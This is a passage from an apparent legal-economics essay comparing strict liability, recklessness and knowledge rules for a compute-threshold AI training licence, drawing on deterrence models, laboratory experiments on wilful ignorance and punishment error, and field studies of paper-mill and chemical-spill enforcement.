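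A developer can also stay within a recklessness rule on every run while creating a large total risk. If it makes ten runs that each have a 4% chance of crossing the threshold, no single run is reckless, but the chance that at least one crosses is about a third. Strict liability makes people account for how often they do something risky, which Polinsky and Shavell call a fundamental advantage of the rule. For example, drivers who pay only for accidents they cause carelessly drive too many miles. If they have to pay for every accident they cause, they take the risk of each additional mile into account.

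A knowledge rule protects honest developers only as far as they trust the courts. Polinsky and Shavell note that people often take excessive precautions to avoid being wrongly found at fault. Suppose a developer with a 10% error expects prosecutors to charge half of those who cross by accident, and courts to wrongly convict a tenth of those charged. With a $2 billion penalty, an accidental crossing carries an expected sanction of $100 million. That is a tenth of the figure under strict liability, but it is enough to restore most of the safety margin. The developer's best plan is about 82% of the threshold, compared with 76% under strict liability.

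### Shareholders and managers

The calculations so far assume a risk-neutral developer, one that cares only about average outcomes. A risk-averse developer would rather take a sure loss than a gamble with the same average loss. Calfee and Craswell show that risk aversion strengthens the tendency to hold back too much.

Polinsky and Shavell argue that a smaller fine is enough to deter risk-averse people, and that the fear of a fine is itself a burden. If courts sometimes punish the innocent, law-abiding people bear that burden too. Because they usually far outnumber violators, sparing them this fear can justify a much lower fine.

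Shareholders in a large company have little reason to be risk-averse about its fines. An investor with $10,000 in a developer worth $100 billion would lose about $200 if the company paid a $2 billion penalty, and probably owns shares in many other companies. Managers have more reason to be risk-averse because they can't spread the risk of losing their career or going to prison in the same way.

Caution also costs managers little of their own money. An executive whose bonus is 1% of a run's value loses $5,000 for each percentage point of compute the company gives up, while shareholders lose $495,000. A nervous executive can therefore reduce their personal risk mostly at shareholders' expense.

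In the safety-margin model, though, fear of the sanction changes the plan only modestly. If the expected sanction rises fiftyfold, to $50 billion, the best plan falls only from 76% to 70% of the threshold with a 10% error, and from 91% to 88% with a 3% error. Large errors are so rare under a normal distribution that a few more points of margin make a crossing extremely unlikely. An executive who dreads prison should therefore care more about the accuracy of the count than about the length of the sentence. This holds only if the executive believes the error figure. Someone who suspects that a forgotten dataset or an unfavorable court ruling could add 25% to the total may refuse to approve any run near the threshold.

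Other managers may take too many risks. Coffee (2022) describes managers as "the least deterred constituency" and the one best placed to monitor and change what a corporation does. A manager whose bonus depends on releasing a larger model may have left the company by the time anyone checks the total. Khanna (2022), in *What Rises from the Ashes?*, adds that attempts to prosecute executives usually fail because there is little evidence of the required mental state. A knowledge rule may therefore do little to deter executives.

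### Punishing employees as well as the company

It often makes no difference whether the law fines the company or the employee because, as Polinsky and Shavell explain, the two can shift the cost between them by contract. If the law fines an engineer who is more risk-averse than the company, the company can agree to pay the fine.

An employer's fine stops working as a deterrent when the employee can't afford it. Suppose an engineer with $500,000 in savings will receive a $1 million bonus if a model is ready on time, and can meet the deadline by leaving discarded reinforcement-learning attempts out of the count. If the company has a 20% chance of finding out, the engineer's expected loss from forfeiting both the bonus and the savings is only $300,000. The company could face a $2 billion penalty for what this engineer does, but it can't threaten anything larger, because an employer can punish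 only with money or dismissal.

Polinsky and Shavell (1993), in *Should Employees Be Subject to Fines and Imprisonment*, find that imprisoning employees may be worthwhile in cases like the engineer's, even if the company can pay the whole fine. Segerson and Tietenberg (1992) reach a similar conclusion about environmental offenses, including cases where a legal cap keeps fines too low.

This argument supports prison for the engineer who hid compute, who would be guilty under a knowledge rule. An engineer who miscopied a number gained nothing that a penalty could outweigh, so the argument doesn't support imprisoning them.

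A company can't pay more than it owns. If a startup has $100 million left after its training run and faces a 50% chance of conviction, its expected sanction for crossing the threshold is at most $50 million. If its standard error is 10%, it does best to plan for about 85% of the threshold, while a company able to pay the whole fine would plan for 76%.

Limited assets are also a reason to have a licensing offense at all. Polinsky and Shavell compare fining a company for using a substandard chemical tank with fining it only if the tank bursts. If the tank has a 10% chance of causing a $10 million spill, a guaranteed $1 million fine for using it deters as well as a $10 million fine for the spill, and more companies can pay it. If an unlicensed frontier AI training run had one chance in a thousand of causing a $1 trillion catastrophe, the expected harm would be $1 billion. A few developers could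 pay a $1 billion fine for the run, but nobody could pay $1 trillion for the catastrophe.

### Why a company might avoid checking on its own staff

Internal audits can prevent violations, but they can also give prosecutors evidence. Arlen (1994) showed in *The Potentially Perverse Effects of Corporate Criminal Liability* that corporate liability can therefore discourage companies from policing themselves.

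Suppose there is a 4% chance that someone at a company will hide an overrun, and a 20% chance that the government will then convict the company. An internal audit would halve the chance of a hidden overrun to 2%, but raise the chance of conviction if there is one to 60%. With a $2 billion penalty, the company expects to pay $16 million if it doesn't audit and $24 million if it does. It will therefore skip the audit, even though auditing would prevent $20 million of expected harm if each overrun does $1 billion of damage.

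Raising the penalty to $10 billion makes this worse, because the audit would then add $40 million to the company's expected penalty. The penalty needs to be lower for a company that has audited. Arlen and Kraakman (1997) favor a mixed system that rewards companies for policing themselves but still holds them liable for the harm divided by the chance of detection. In the example, that is about $1.7 billion for a company that audits and $5 billion for one that doesn't. The expected penalties are then $20 million and $40 million, so auditing saves the company as much as it saves society.

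Arlen's problem arises under strict liability, where an audit can only reveal an offense. A corporate knowledge rule adds to the problem because an audit can also supply the knowledge that makes the company guilty. The company may be innocent until someone adds up the compute.

The strength of this effect depends on whose knowledge counts as the company's. One of the tests described earlier counts a single employee's knowledge, and the other counts the combined knowledge of several. *Toward More Efficient Corporate Knowledge* (2018) describes a narrower test that counts only what senior people know.

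Diamantis (2019) argues in *Functional Corporate Knowledge* that the single-employee test gives companies a strong incentive to leave information scattered. The law in the Bank of New England case set a threshold much like one for compute by requiring banks to report cash transactions above $10,000. Several tellers had cashed checks for the same customer that together exceeded that sum, and another employee knew the reporting rule but not about the transactions. No employee knew enough to be guilty, but the appeals court upheld the bank's conviction.

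Diamantis points out that combining the employees' knowledge gives only a list of separate amounts, so to convict, the court also had to treat the bank as having added them up. A similar case would arise at a laboratory where one team knows it used 6 × 10^25 operations, another knows it used 5 × 10^25, and a lawyer knows that the threshold is 10^26. Under the single-employee test, the company doesn't know that it crossed the threshold, and it benefits from keeping the teams apart. Under the court's approach it does know, and it has to keep track of every fact and everything that follows from those facts. Diamantis thinks this approach pushes companies toward unlimited compliance spending, and most federal appeals courts disfavor the approach.

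Khanna (2000), in *Corporate Liability Standards*, concluded that mental-state rules are generally undesirable for corporations because they make a company liable only if enough information exists inside it. Khanna also found strict liability and negligence imperfect on their own and preferred a mixture. For AI licensing, a mixture might combine strict civil liability for the company, lower penalties for good records, and prison only for individuals who knowingly hid compute. The models here support that design fairly well. Under it, the company would have a reason to count its compute, and an engineer who reported bad news honestly would not risk prison.

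### A large laboratory, a startup and a university group

A large laboratory can probably measure the size of a training run to within a few percent, and a $1 million legal opinion adds only 0.5% to the cost of a $200 million run. Under strict civil liability, it would plan runs at 91% to 97% of the threshold, or buy a license if one cost about $5 million. Its executives would have little personal reason to go lower, because insurance and indemnity (a company's promise to cover an employee's costs) usually soften civil penalties for them, as Khanna (2022) notes. A legislature can ban such payments, as US law essentially does for indemnities in foreign bribery cases. Neither insurance nor indemnity protects executives from prison, so criminal liability would make them more cautious than shareholders would like.

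A startup's founders can rely less on indemnity, because the promise is worthless if the fine bankrupts the company. They also tend to have most of their wealth in the company, which makes them more careful than the cap on its losses would suggest. An insurer covering a $100 million fine would pay out $6.7 million on average for a run planned at 90% of the threshold with a 10% error, but only $0.3 million for one planned at 80%. Premiums based on an inspection of the plan would therefore give the startup a reason to measure better or train a smaller model, while charging everyone the same premium would remove that reason.

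A university group can't afford a run of 10^26 FLOP, but it could cross the threshold by fine-tuning someone else's model if the law counts the original compute. Suppose outsiders estimate that the model took 9 × 10^25 FLOP to train, with a standard error of 30%. There is then about a 36% chance that the model is over the threshold before the group starts. Under strict liability, the group's safest course is to choose a much smaller model, since one estimated at 5 × 10^25 FLOP would have only a 0.04% chance of being over. Under a knowledge rule, it could use the larger model, because knowledge requires practical certainty and a 36% chance falls far short of that.

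The university's administrators would probably be stricter than the researchers, because they gain almost nothing from one more paper and would have to answer for a prosecution. Legal advice wouldn't help much. A $100,000 opinion would take half the budget of a $200,000 project, and a lawyer can't supply a compute figure that the original developer never published. A clause that let later users rely on the original developer's stated compute total would protect such groups, if the law also required the developer to state one.

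## Laboratory experiments on punishment, error and deliberate ignorance

In the economic models, a developer compares its gain with its expected penalty and avoids facts that could only hurt it in court. Court records are a poor test of whether people behave this way, because nobody can be sure who was guilty or what an offender knew. In a laboratory, the experimenter sets the odds and sees every choice. No published experiment seems to model a compute threshold, so the evidence comes from games about theft, accidents and sharing money.

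### Punishing people who obeyed the rule

Rizzolli and Stanca (2012), in *Judicial Errors and Crime Deterrence*, gave 192 students in Milan the chance to steal €10 from an anonymous partner. Thieves kept the money but paid a €10 fine if convicted. In the first study, 48 students started with €10. When only thieves were fined and none escaped, stealing earned nothing, but 29% of the students still stole. When half of the thieves escaped the fine, 81% stole. When all thieves were fined but half of the honest students were fined too, 87% stole.

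Both kinds of error made stealing worth €5 more, on average, than staying honest. In Rizzolli and Stanca's model, someone who cares only about average outcomes stays honest if:

fine ÷ gain > 1 ÷ (1 − chance that an innocent person is convicted − chance that a guilty person is acquitted)

The two error rates have the same effect in this formula. If they add up to 50%, the fine has to be more than twice the gain, but in the experiment the fine only equaled the gain.

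The other 144 students each made a single choice under one of four conditions.

| Starting money | Court error | Outcome of staying honest | Outcome of stealing | Share who stole |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| €10 | Half of thieves escape | €10 | €10 or €20 | 75% |
| €10 | Half of honest students pay | €0 or €10 | €10 | 92% |
| €0 | Half of thieves escape | €0 | €0 or €10 | 94% |
| €20 | Half of honest students pay | €10 or €20 | €20 | 78% |

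Among students who started with €10, convicting the innocent weakened deterrence more than acquitting the guilty. The other two rows show that this difference came from how much money the students stood to have, not from the type of error. Students stole more when the choice was between having nothing and having €10, and less when they were sure of at least €10. Economists expect this of risk-averse people, for whom an extra €10 matters more when they have little. Once Rizzolli and Stanca allowed for this, the two errors weakened deterrence equally. Each row covers only 36 students, so the percentages are rough.

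This matters for strict liability, which punishes some developers that took care. Those convictions are legally correct, but they affect a laboratory's decision to take care as the fines on honest students do, because a careful laboratory can no longer be sure to avoid punishment. Suppose a careless laboratory has a 40% chance of crossing the threshold, a careful one has a 10% chance, and crossing carries an expected sanction of $1 billion. Care then saves an expected $300 million under strict liability, compared with $400 million under a negligence rule that courts apply perfectly, because a careful laboratory never pays under the negligence rule.

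Strict liability therefore removes a quarter of the incentive to take care in this example, whereas the errors in the experiment removed half of the incentive to stay honest. The remaining incentive of $300 million is also far more than the cost of care. The Milan results are a reason to expect that deterrence would weaken, but not collapse, when the law punishes careful people. They can't show whether strict liability would scare developers away from lawful work, because the students couldn't leave the game.

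Later experiments differ on which error is worse. Rizzolli and Tremewan (2018), in *Hard labor in the lab*, report that one team found wrongful convictions more damaging in a game between an employer and a worker, while another found the two errors equally damaging in a game in which players contributed to a common fund. Their own experiment used a laboratory version of imprisonment. Some participants convicted of theft had to repeat a tedious task, dragging 96 on-screen sliders to the exact middle of their lines. Others paid a fine equal to what they had said they would pay to avoid it.

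Rizzolli and Tremewan also compared a lenient court, which acquitted more of the guilty, with a severe court, which convicted more of the innocent. The fewest people stole when a severe court imposed the tedious task. Rizzolli and Tremewan suggest that this combination expresses stronger disapproval of theft. But those who still stole took more, so the total stolen hardly differed. If developers reacted the same way, strict liability with prison might produce fewer but larger violations, which would be a poor result for a law meant to reduce catastrophic risk.

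### Strict liability compared with negligence

*Relative Performance of Liability Rules* (Angelova, Armantier and colleagues, 2013) tested the two rules on students at the University of Jena. An arithmetic task eliminated the two weakest performers in each session, and the remaining 180 students each received 40 tokens, worth about €6.70. In each of up to ten rounds, a student faced a 5% chance of causing an accident that wiped out another participant's money. Paying one token, about 17 cents, cut the chance to 1%.

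Under strict liability, a student who caused an accident had to compensate the victim as far as their money allowed. Under negligence, only students who had skipped the precaution had to pay. A third group never had to pay.

| Rule | Share of decisions in which students paid for safety | Prediction for self-interested students |
|---|---|---|
| No liability | 50% | 0% |
| Strict liability | 66% | 100% |
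| Negligence | 70% | 100% |

Both liability rules clearly increased care, and the difference between them was not statistically significant. But the sample was too small to show that the rules are equivalent. With 60 students per rule and the variation that Angelova and colleagues report, the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from 9 points in favor of strict liability to 17 points in favor of negligence.

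The group without liability is the most useful comparison for AI licensing, because a laboratory that crosses the threshold by accident under a knowledge rule also pays nothing whether or not it took care. Supporters of strict liability can point to the rise from 50% to 66%, but the negligence rule had at least as large an effect in this experiment. The students who took care without being liable seem to have done so for the victim's sake, since those who described themselves as selfish were less likely to pay for safety. A laboratory 5% over a compute threshold has no visible victim, so conscience may influence it less.

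Students could only buy the precaution or not, but a developer can choose any safety margin. An older experiment by Kornhauser and Schotter (1990) let people choose how much care to take over 35 rounds. According to Angelova and colleagues, care was stable and close to the legal standard under negligence, but under strict liability people took too much care at first and too little toward the end. If developers did the same, their safety margins would be wide when the law was new and narrow after several uneventful runs, so each of the rival predictions about strict liability would be right for a while. But nobody in that game suffered when an accident happened, which may have made carelessness easier.

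A third experiment slightly favors strict liability. In *Laws and Norms*, Deffains, Espinosa and Fluet let participants choose actions that benefited themselves but could cost strangers money. Some faced a perfectly enforced law, and others a law enforced too weakly to make harmful choices unprofitable. Liability made people more considerate, and strict liability appeared to do so more than negligence. Deffains and Fluet's model of stigma usually predicts the opposite, but that model depends on other people learning about a conviction and drawing conclusions from it.

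These experiments give fairly good evidence that people take more care when they have to pay for accidents, but they don't allow us to rank strict liability and negligence with confidence. Angelova and colleagues also warn that a company's attitude to risk can't be inferred directly from an individual's. A student makes a decision about 17 cents alone and in seconds, while a developer's decision passes through engineers, lawyers and executives, who may be more careful than a student or may each assume that someone else has checked the total.

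### Certain fines and severe fines

A knowledge rule makes violations harder to prove, and a legislature could try to compensate by raising the penalty. Experiments can test whether people respond equally to two threats with the same expected penalty.

In *Certainty of Punishment versus Severity of Punishment* (Friesen 2009), 139 students at the University of Queensland decided 30 times whether to comply with a regulation. Complying had a fixed cost, and violating it risked an inspection and a fine. Friesen varied the chance of inspection and the size of the fine but kept the expected fine constant. For example, a 50% chance of a $4 fine and a 10% chance of a $20 fine both have an expected fine of $2. One randomly chosen decision counted for payment, and participants earned about 30 Australian dollars on average.

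Severe fines deterred these students more than frequent ones. Risk aversion may explain this, since 83% of the students were risk-averse in a separate set of lottery choices and only 4% preferred risk. For risk-averse people, the larger penalty would more than make up for the lower chance of conviction.

Friesen describes a 1995 experiment by Block and Gerety in which students and prisoners played a price-fixing game. The students responded more to larger fines, and the prisoners more to a higher chance of detection. A company that trains in secret has taken a large gamble, so it may resemble the prisoners more than the students. If so, a larger penalty would not fully make up for a lower chance of conviction. Friesen also cites an emissions-trading experiment in which the same expected penalty had the same effect whether the chance of detection was low or high. Field studies of crime usually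 find that certainty of punishment deters more than severity.

Raising penalties can also lower the chance of conviction. *The Impact of Fine Size and Uncertainty on Punishment and Deterrence* (2015) combines a model with a laboratory experiment in which some participants decide whether to punish others. When the punishers can't be sure that a violation occurred, a higher fine may make them less willing to impose it, which weakens its deterrent effect. Jurors who doubted a compute estimate might similarly refuse to send an engineer to prison for 20 years. Participants in all of these games were told the odds, while developers would have to guess them.

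### Choosing not to know

Under a knowledge rule, a developer may benefit from not adding up its compute. *Exploiting Moral Wiggle Room* (Kuang, Dana and Weber, 2007) introduced a game that psychologists and economists have used to test whether people avoid facts for a similar reason. A participant chooses between $6 and $5 for themselves. In the open version, taking $6 leaves a stranger with $1, and taking $5 gives the stranger $5. In the hidden version, the participant doesn't know which choice is better for the stranger, but can find out for free by clicking a button.

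In the hidden version, 44% of participants never clicked, and people were significantly less generous than in the open version. *Exploiting moral wiggle room* (Larson and Capra, 2009) confirmed the result in a double-blind experiment, so the participants were probably not just worried about what the experimenter would think of them.

*Ignorance by choice*, a 2023 meta-analysis by Vu, Soraperra and colleagues, combined 33,603 decisions by 6,531 participants in such games. People were 15.6 percentage points more likely to be generous when they were told the consequences than when they could remain ignorant (Medical Xpress, 2023). People who chose to learn the consequences were also 7 points more generous than people who were simply told. Those who choose to learn are partly a different kind of person, and the same is probably true of companies. A developer that voluntarily measures its compute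 might have obeyed the law anyway, so its good record would not show how measurement changes a reluctant developer's behavior.

Deliberate ignorance is a real effect, but it varies between experiments. *Willful Ignorance in Social Decisions* (Grossman and Hua, 2025) reviewed 14 studies in which 45% of 3,332 participants chose not to know, with the share ranging from 16% to 73%. Some experiments found no effect, including some with Norwegian participants, some on charitable donations and some using trust games. Small changes in the wording or screen layout could alter the result considerably, and some participants who didn't click to reveal the information were probably not paying attention.

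The default was one of the largest influences on whether people stayed ignorant. In a 2014 experiment by Grossman, ignorance was most common when participants had to act to get the information. It fell sharply when they had to choose whether to see it, and fell further when it appeared unless they declined it. This supports a statutory duty to keep a running compute count, because an executive whose screen shows the total automatically would have to act deliberately to stay ignorant.

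In these games, ignorance protects the participant's conscience, whereas in a training run it can protect the developer's legal position. The legal motive could be much stronger, since it was worth $11 million to the laboratory in the earlier example. Looking is also free in the game, and Grossman and Hua report that people avoid information less when it is cheaper. The experiments therefore support the claim that people use ignorance as an excuse, but their percentages can't be used to estimate how many developers would leave their compute uncounted.

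In *Does Willful Ignorance Deflect Punishment?*, Bartling, Engl and Weber (2013) added a third person who could punish the decision-maker after seeing the choice and its result. When a choice turned out to be unfair, the third person punished decision-makers less if they had avoided the information than if they had looked and made the same choice. But the third person also gave some punishment for ignorance itself, even when it did no harm. Ordinary people seem to treat deliberate ignorance as a fault, though a smaller one than knowledge. A judge who tells jurors to treat willful blindness as full knowledge may be asking them to be harsher than they think fair.

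### An experiment on the two predictions

None of these experiments lets people choose how close to a threshold to plan, how accurately to measure and whether to leave, but one that did could test the rival predictions directly. Each participant would receive $40 and a project that earns $2 at its full size of 100 units, and less if it is smaller. The participant would choose a planned size, and the actual size would differ from it with a standard error of 10%. Under strict liability, going over 100 units would cost the whole $40. The stakes are in the same proportion as a $50 million run with a $1 billion expected sanction, so a risk-neutral participant who didn't improve the measurement would plan for about 76 units. Participants could pay 16 cents to cut the error to 3%, drop the project, or move it somewhere without a threshold for a guaranteed $1.50. In some sessions they could also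 buy a license for 20 cents. The experimenters would randomly assign strict liability, recklessness or knowledge, and a computer could apply each standard exactly because it would have a record of the chance of crossing that each participant had seen. If supporters of strict liability are right, more people will pay for the better measurement under that rule. Opponents predict that people will instead plan much smaller projects, or leave more often, than the odds justify. Detecting a ten-point difference in the share who buy the better measurement would take roughly 400 people per rule, ideally including engineers and compliance staff as well as students.

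## Studies of enforcement and strict liability in regulated industries

American paper mills already work under a rule much like a compute threshold. Each mill's permit limits how much waste it can put into a river in a month. Under the Clean Water Act, a mill that exceeds the limit owes a civil penalty whether or not it was at fault, while a criminal conviction requires at least negligence. The mill has to measure its own discharges and report them every month, and an employee who deliberately falsifies a report can go to prison. This is close to the combination that came out best for AI developers in the economic models, with strict civil liability for the company and prison only for people who hide what it did.

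### How a fine affects other companies

Shimshack and Ward (2005), in *Regulator Reputation, Enforcement, and Environmental Compliance*, followed 217 large mills from 1988 to 1996. The mills reported 423 violations of their limits for two common pollutants. Regulators imposed only 24 fines for them, averaging $48,000 each, or about $2,700 per violation.

Fines were few, but a fine on one mill reduced the chance of a violation over the following year by about 64% across all the mills in that state. The fined mill improved only slightly more than the others, and the difference could be due to chance. Shimshack and Ward controlled for inspections, season, production and each mill's record, but a simple comparison of years with and without a recent fine gave nearly the same result, a 62% drop.

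Shimshack and Ward think a fine changes what every mill in the state believes about the regulator. Most violations went unpunished, so until a mill saw a neighbor fined, it could reasonably assume that nothing would happen to it. A fine can also bring bad publicity and spoil a mill's relationship with the regulator, so the full cost is probably higher than $48,000.

Shimshack and Ward could not detect any effect from the 44 formal orders and notices that regulators issued without fines in the same period. An extra inspection reduced violations, but by much less than a fine did. Inspections may still be useful, because the average mill already had about one a year, and its monthly reports revealed violations even when no inspector came.

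A first conviction for unlicensed AI training could have a similar effect on other developers, since the few companies that can afford a frontier run would all hear about it. But the effect of a fine on the mills faded quickly. By the second year the estimated drop in violations was only 27%, which could be due to chance. If prosecutors brought an AI case once every five years, developers might believe for most of that time that nobody enforced the law. Developers may remember a prison sentence longer than mills remember a $48,000 fine, but the mill data can't show whether they would.

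The mills also differ from AI developers in how regulators find violations. Mills report their own violations, so a mill mostly has to guess whether the regulator will punish a violation the regulator already knows about. An AI regulator would often have to discover the training run first. A reporting duty might work for a developer near the threshold that is willing to report going over it, but a deliberate violator would not report.

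Even the evidence on mills depends on honest self-reporting. Shimshack and Ward found that mills reported about the same compliance whether or not an inspector was present, which suggests that they were not routinely lying. But a mill could have passed this test by cutting its discharges only while the inspector was there, and managers had warning because inspectors had to discuss their plans with them beforehand.

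### Mills that were already below the limit

In a later study, *Enforcement and Over-Compliance* (2008), Shimshack and Ward looked at mills that were obeying the law. They followed 251 mills in 28 states over 14 years, during which regulators issued 39 fines averaging $32,700. On average, the mills discharged less than 40% of what their permits allowed. After another mill in the same state was fined, their discharges fell by about 7%.

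The table shows the estimated fall at four points in the distribution, from cleaner mills to dirtier ones. Oxygen-consuming waste is organic matter that uses up the oxygen in a river as it decays. All figures are percentages of the permitted amount.

| Position among mills | Oxygen-consuming waste: usual level | Fall after a fine on another mill | Suspended solids: usual level | Fall after a fine on another mill |
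|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25th percentile | 17% | 2.6 points | 13% | 2.2 points |
| Median | 33% | 2.3 points | 25% | 3.5 points |
| 75th percentile | 55% | 3.9 points | 43% | 5.3 points |
| 90th percentile | 75% | 4.1 points | 62% | 5.7 points |

Even a mill that discharges only a third of its limit may have reason to fear a fine. Treatment plants rely on bacteria, which react to temperature, acidity and sunlight, so discharges can jump without warning. Mills that normally discharged less than half of their limit for oxygen-consuming waste committed about half of the violations for that pollutant.

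Shimshack and Ward explain the response with a model much like the one for developers' safety margins. Let P be the chance that the regulator fines a violation, and F(z) the fine a mill would expect from random overruns if it aimed to discharge z and the regulator fined every violation. By aiming slightly lower, the mill reduces its expected fine at the rate:

P × F′(z)

If a fine on another mill makes P seem higher, the mills most likely to exceed the limit by accident should cut back the most after seeing the fine. The data showed this pattern for oxygen-consuming waste but not for suspended solids. The same treatment removes both pollutants, so the solids probably fell as a side effect.

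This is some of the best field evidence for the opponents' prediction that strict liability makes law-abiding companies hold back. It also suggests that companies leave a larger margin when their own results are less predictable, which fits the safety-margin model. A developer with good logs should therefore hold back less than a mill, because it can count operations far more precisely than a mill can control bacteria.

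The size of the effect doesn't carry over to AI as easily. A cut of 2.4 percentage points, roughly the average response in the study, would cost a developer $1.2 million on the $50 million run in the earlier examples. But the mills were reacting to fines in the tens of thousands of dollars, while a developer might face a $2 billion penalty or prison. Fear of fines also may not be what kept the mills below 40% of their limits in the first place. Shimshack and Ward explain only the changes after a fine, and other researchers have pointed to pressure from customers and local communities.

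When a mill discharges less than its permit allows, the river is cleaner and the public may gain, but the public usually gets no such benefit when a developer uses less training compute than a legal threshold allows.

The mill studies are less informative about the supporters' prediction that strict liability would make developers measure. Mills measure their discharges because the law requires it, and all of them did so throughout both studies, so the data don't show whether the threat of a fine alone would have made them start.

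### Does certainty matter more than severity for companies?

The mill studies fit the usual finding that certainty of punishment deters crime more than severity does, since small fines worked well once mills expected the regulator to impose them. The studies don't prove it, because they can't separate the effect of a fine's size from the effect of being fined at all.

In one version of their 2005 analysis, Shimshack and Ward used the size of fines and estimated that a 1% larger fine reduced violations by about 0.11%, which would mean that doubling a fine cuts violations by about 7%. But this version used the logarithm of total fines, which changes nearly five times as much from no fine to $48,000 as from $48,000 to $480,000. The estimate therefore mostly reflects whether there was a fine at all.

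Other evidence suggests that severity also matters. Shimshack and Ward cite a 2002 study by Stafford, which found that companies handling hazardous waste committed fewer violations after the maximum penalty rose. Stafford had no data on actual enforcement, however, so inspectors may have become stricter at the same time.

In *What Works?*, Schell-Busey, Simpson and colleagues (2016) combined 80 estimates from 58 studies of corporate crime. They grouped the studies by whether they tested laws, punitive sanctions, regulatory policy or several treatments at once. Among the single treatments, only regulatory policy significantly deterred companies, and its effect varied with the type of study. Combinations of treatments consistently deterred both companies and individuals. Schell-Busey and colleagues recommend regular inspections with some cooperation or education, and think a mixture of measures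 would probably have the most effect.

This seems to conflict with the findings on paper mills, where fines worked and formal notices did not. Both findings can hold if penalties depend on a working system of inspection and reporting. The mills already had such a system when they were fined, so a fine could make a large difference. A harsh law without inspections would give companies little reason to expect punishment.

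The review by Schell-Busey and colleagues is a weak basis for ranking these tools. It covers everything that researchers have called corporate crime, and a treatment can fail to reach statistical significance because there are too few good studies of it. The International Initiative for Impact Evaluation, which grades research reviews, gives the review a low confidence rating, although it gives a high one to *Corporate Crime Deterrence* (Simpson, Rorie and colleagues, 2014), an earlier review by much the same team.

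The certainty of punishment probably matters more than its severity for companies, at least where penalties are already large enough to hurt. This suggests that an AI licensing law would deter more by adding reporting duties and inspectors than by raising the maximum sentence from ten years to twenty. It also gives some support to strict civil liability, which makes penalties more certain by making violations easier to prove.

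### State laws on toxic spills

American state laws on contaminated land provide a natural experiment with the liability rule itself. The federal Superfund law makes polluters pay to clean up the worst sites, and many states passed smaller versions for the others. Some states imposed strict liability, while others had to show that the polluter had been careless. The number of states with strict liability rose from 27 in 1987 to 40 in 1995.

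In *Accidents Waiting to Happen*, Alberini and Austin (1999) used these differences to test whether strict liability makes companies more careful. They had no data on safety spending, so they counted the people injured each year in chemical spills at plants in each state. Their answer depended heavily on the method.

| Method | Injuries under strict liability, compared with negligence |
|---|---|
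| Compare states with similar industries | More than twice as many |
| Also allow for lasting differences between states | About 40% more |
| Also allow for the reasons states chose strict liability | About half as many |

Alberini and Austin found that states with more spills and injuries in the past were more likely to adopt strict liability. This explains the first two results better than the idea that strict liability causes accidents. Researchers who ignore it would blame the law for the problem that led states to pass it. The same error could arise with AI if countries adopted the toughest rules after a serious incident and researchers then compared those countries with ones that had never had an incident.

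To correct for this, Alberini and Austin used past spills, education levels and other facts about each state to predict whether it would have strict liability, and then related injuries to that prediction. The method assumes that some of those facts affect current injuries only through the choice of law. That assumption is doubtful for past injuries, since a state with dangerous factories last year probably still has them this year. But this flaw would usually make strict liability look worse, so it probably doesn't explain the favorable result.

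A simpler check also favored strict liability, but the effect was small. In states with strict liability, injuries fell by about 2% for each year since adoption, or 10% over five years. The final version of the study (Alberini and Austin, 2002) again found that strict liability reduced both the number of releases and the harm they caused.

Unreported spills are another problem. The data come from a federal database of reported spills, and a company that has to pay for every spill has more reason not to report one. Some of the apparent improvement could therefore come from companies reporting fewer of their spills. Counting injuries helps, because an injury that puts a worker in the hospital is harder to hide than a leak, but it doesn't remove the problem.

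These studies are moderate evidence that strict liability leads companies to take more care than negligence does, a question the laboratory experiments couldn't settle. They provide no evidence about a knowledge rule.

These laws are also civil, so nobody goes to prison under them for an accidental spill. The cleanup bill usually grows with the damage, which gives companies less reason for excessive caution than a fixed penalty would. The results therefore apply fairly well to a civil fine that grows with the overrun, but much less well to a strict-liability crime.

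### Moving the risk to a company with no money

Strict liability can also change which company does the dangerous work. In 1973 Allied Chemical stopped making a pesticide called Kepone and hired Life Sciences Products, a small company owned by two former Allied employees, to make it instead. Alberini and Austin recount that Life Sciences contaminated its plant and discharged Kepone into the James River. The US Environmental Protection Agency fined the company $3.8 million, but by then it was worth $32 and never paid.

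Ringleb and Wiggins (1990), in *Liability and Large-Scale, Long-term Hazards*, examined whether large companies across the US economy avoided liability by handing hazardous production to small ones. Workers exposed to dangers such as carcinogens may not fall ill until decades later, and by then a small company may have closed. Ringleb and Wiggins estimated from data on new small companies between 1967 and 1980 that the incentive to evade liability had increased the number of small corporations by roughly 20%.

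Alberini and Austin found a related pattern in spills. In states with strict liability, a 1% increase in the number of small manufacturing plants was associated with 1.24% more injuries, while the number of larger plants made no detectable difference. In states with negligence rules, a 1% increase in the number of large plants was associated with 1.73% more injuries. Strict liability may have led large companies to pass risky work to small ones.

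The pattern has other possible explanations. Alberini and Austin counted any plant with fewer than 20 workers as small, but a plant that size can belong to a rich company. They also had only state totals, not records of which company caused each spill. In a 2001 version of the paper, Austin and Alberini suggest that small companies may have specialized in riskier processes, but say that the number of small companies had not necessarily grown in response to the state laws. This is a weaker claim than Ringleb and Wiggins made about the whole economy.

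After the tanker Exxon Valdez spilled 11 million gallons of oil off Alaska in 1989, many states imposed unlimited liability on companies for spills. Brooks (2002), in *Liability and Organizational Choice*, reports that the large oil companies then began carrying more of their oil themselves. The theory above predicts the opposite, and industry observers had expected the companies to hire cheap, poorly funded shippers.

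Brooks explains why with an example. An activity earns $100 if there is no accident and nothing if there is one, and an accident does $1,000 of damage. Spending $10 on care gives a 1% chance of an accident, and spending $2 gives a 2% chance. A large company that does the work itself takes more care and expects to make $79. A contractor with only $500 can't pay for all the damage, so it takes less care. Together the two companies expect to make $86, so hiring the contractor is more profitable.

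Now suppose a court might make the large company pay whatever the contractor can't. If the probability of that is q, the expected profit from hiring the contractor falls to $86 − $10q, which is less than $79 when q is above 70%. If the damage doubles to $2,000, the large company does better to keep the work when q is above 57%. Higher liability therefore discourages hiring contractors if courts are likely enough to hold the large company responsible.

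An AI licensing law would need a rule like this because a developer could set up a company with no assets, have it rent chips, and let it take the blame for an unlicensed run. The money would be harder to hide than in the Kepone case, since the company would have to get $200 million from someone for a run of 10^26 FLOP. The $20 million for a run of 10^25 FLOP would be easier to hide.

The drafter could make any company that pays for or controls an unlicensed run liable for the civil penalty. Criminal liability is harder to extend to the parent company's executives, who are the people most able to avoid liability by acting through the company that trains the model. Even if the offense itself were one of strict liability, prosecuting them as accomplices would normally require proof that they knew about the run and meant to help it.

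### Export controls

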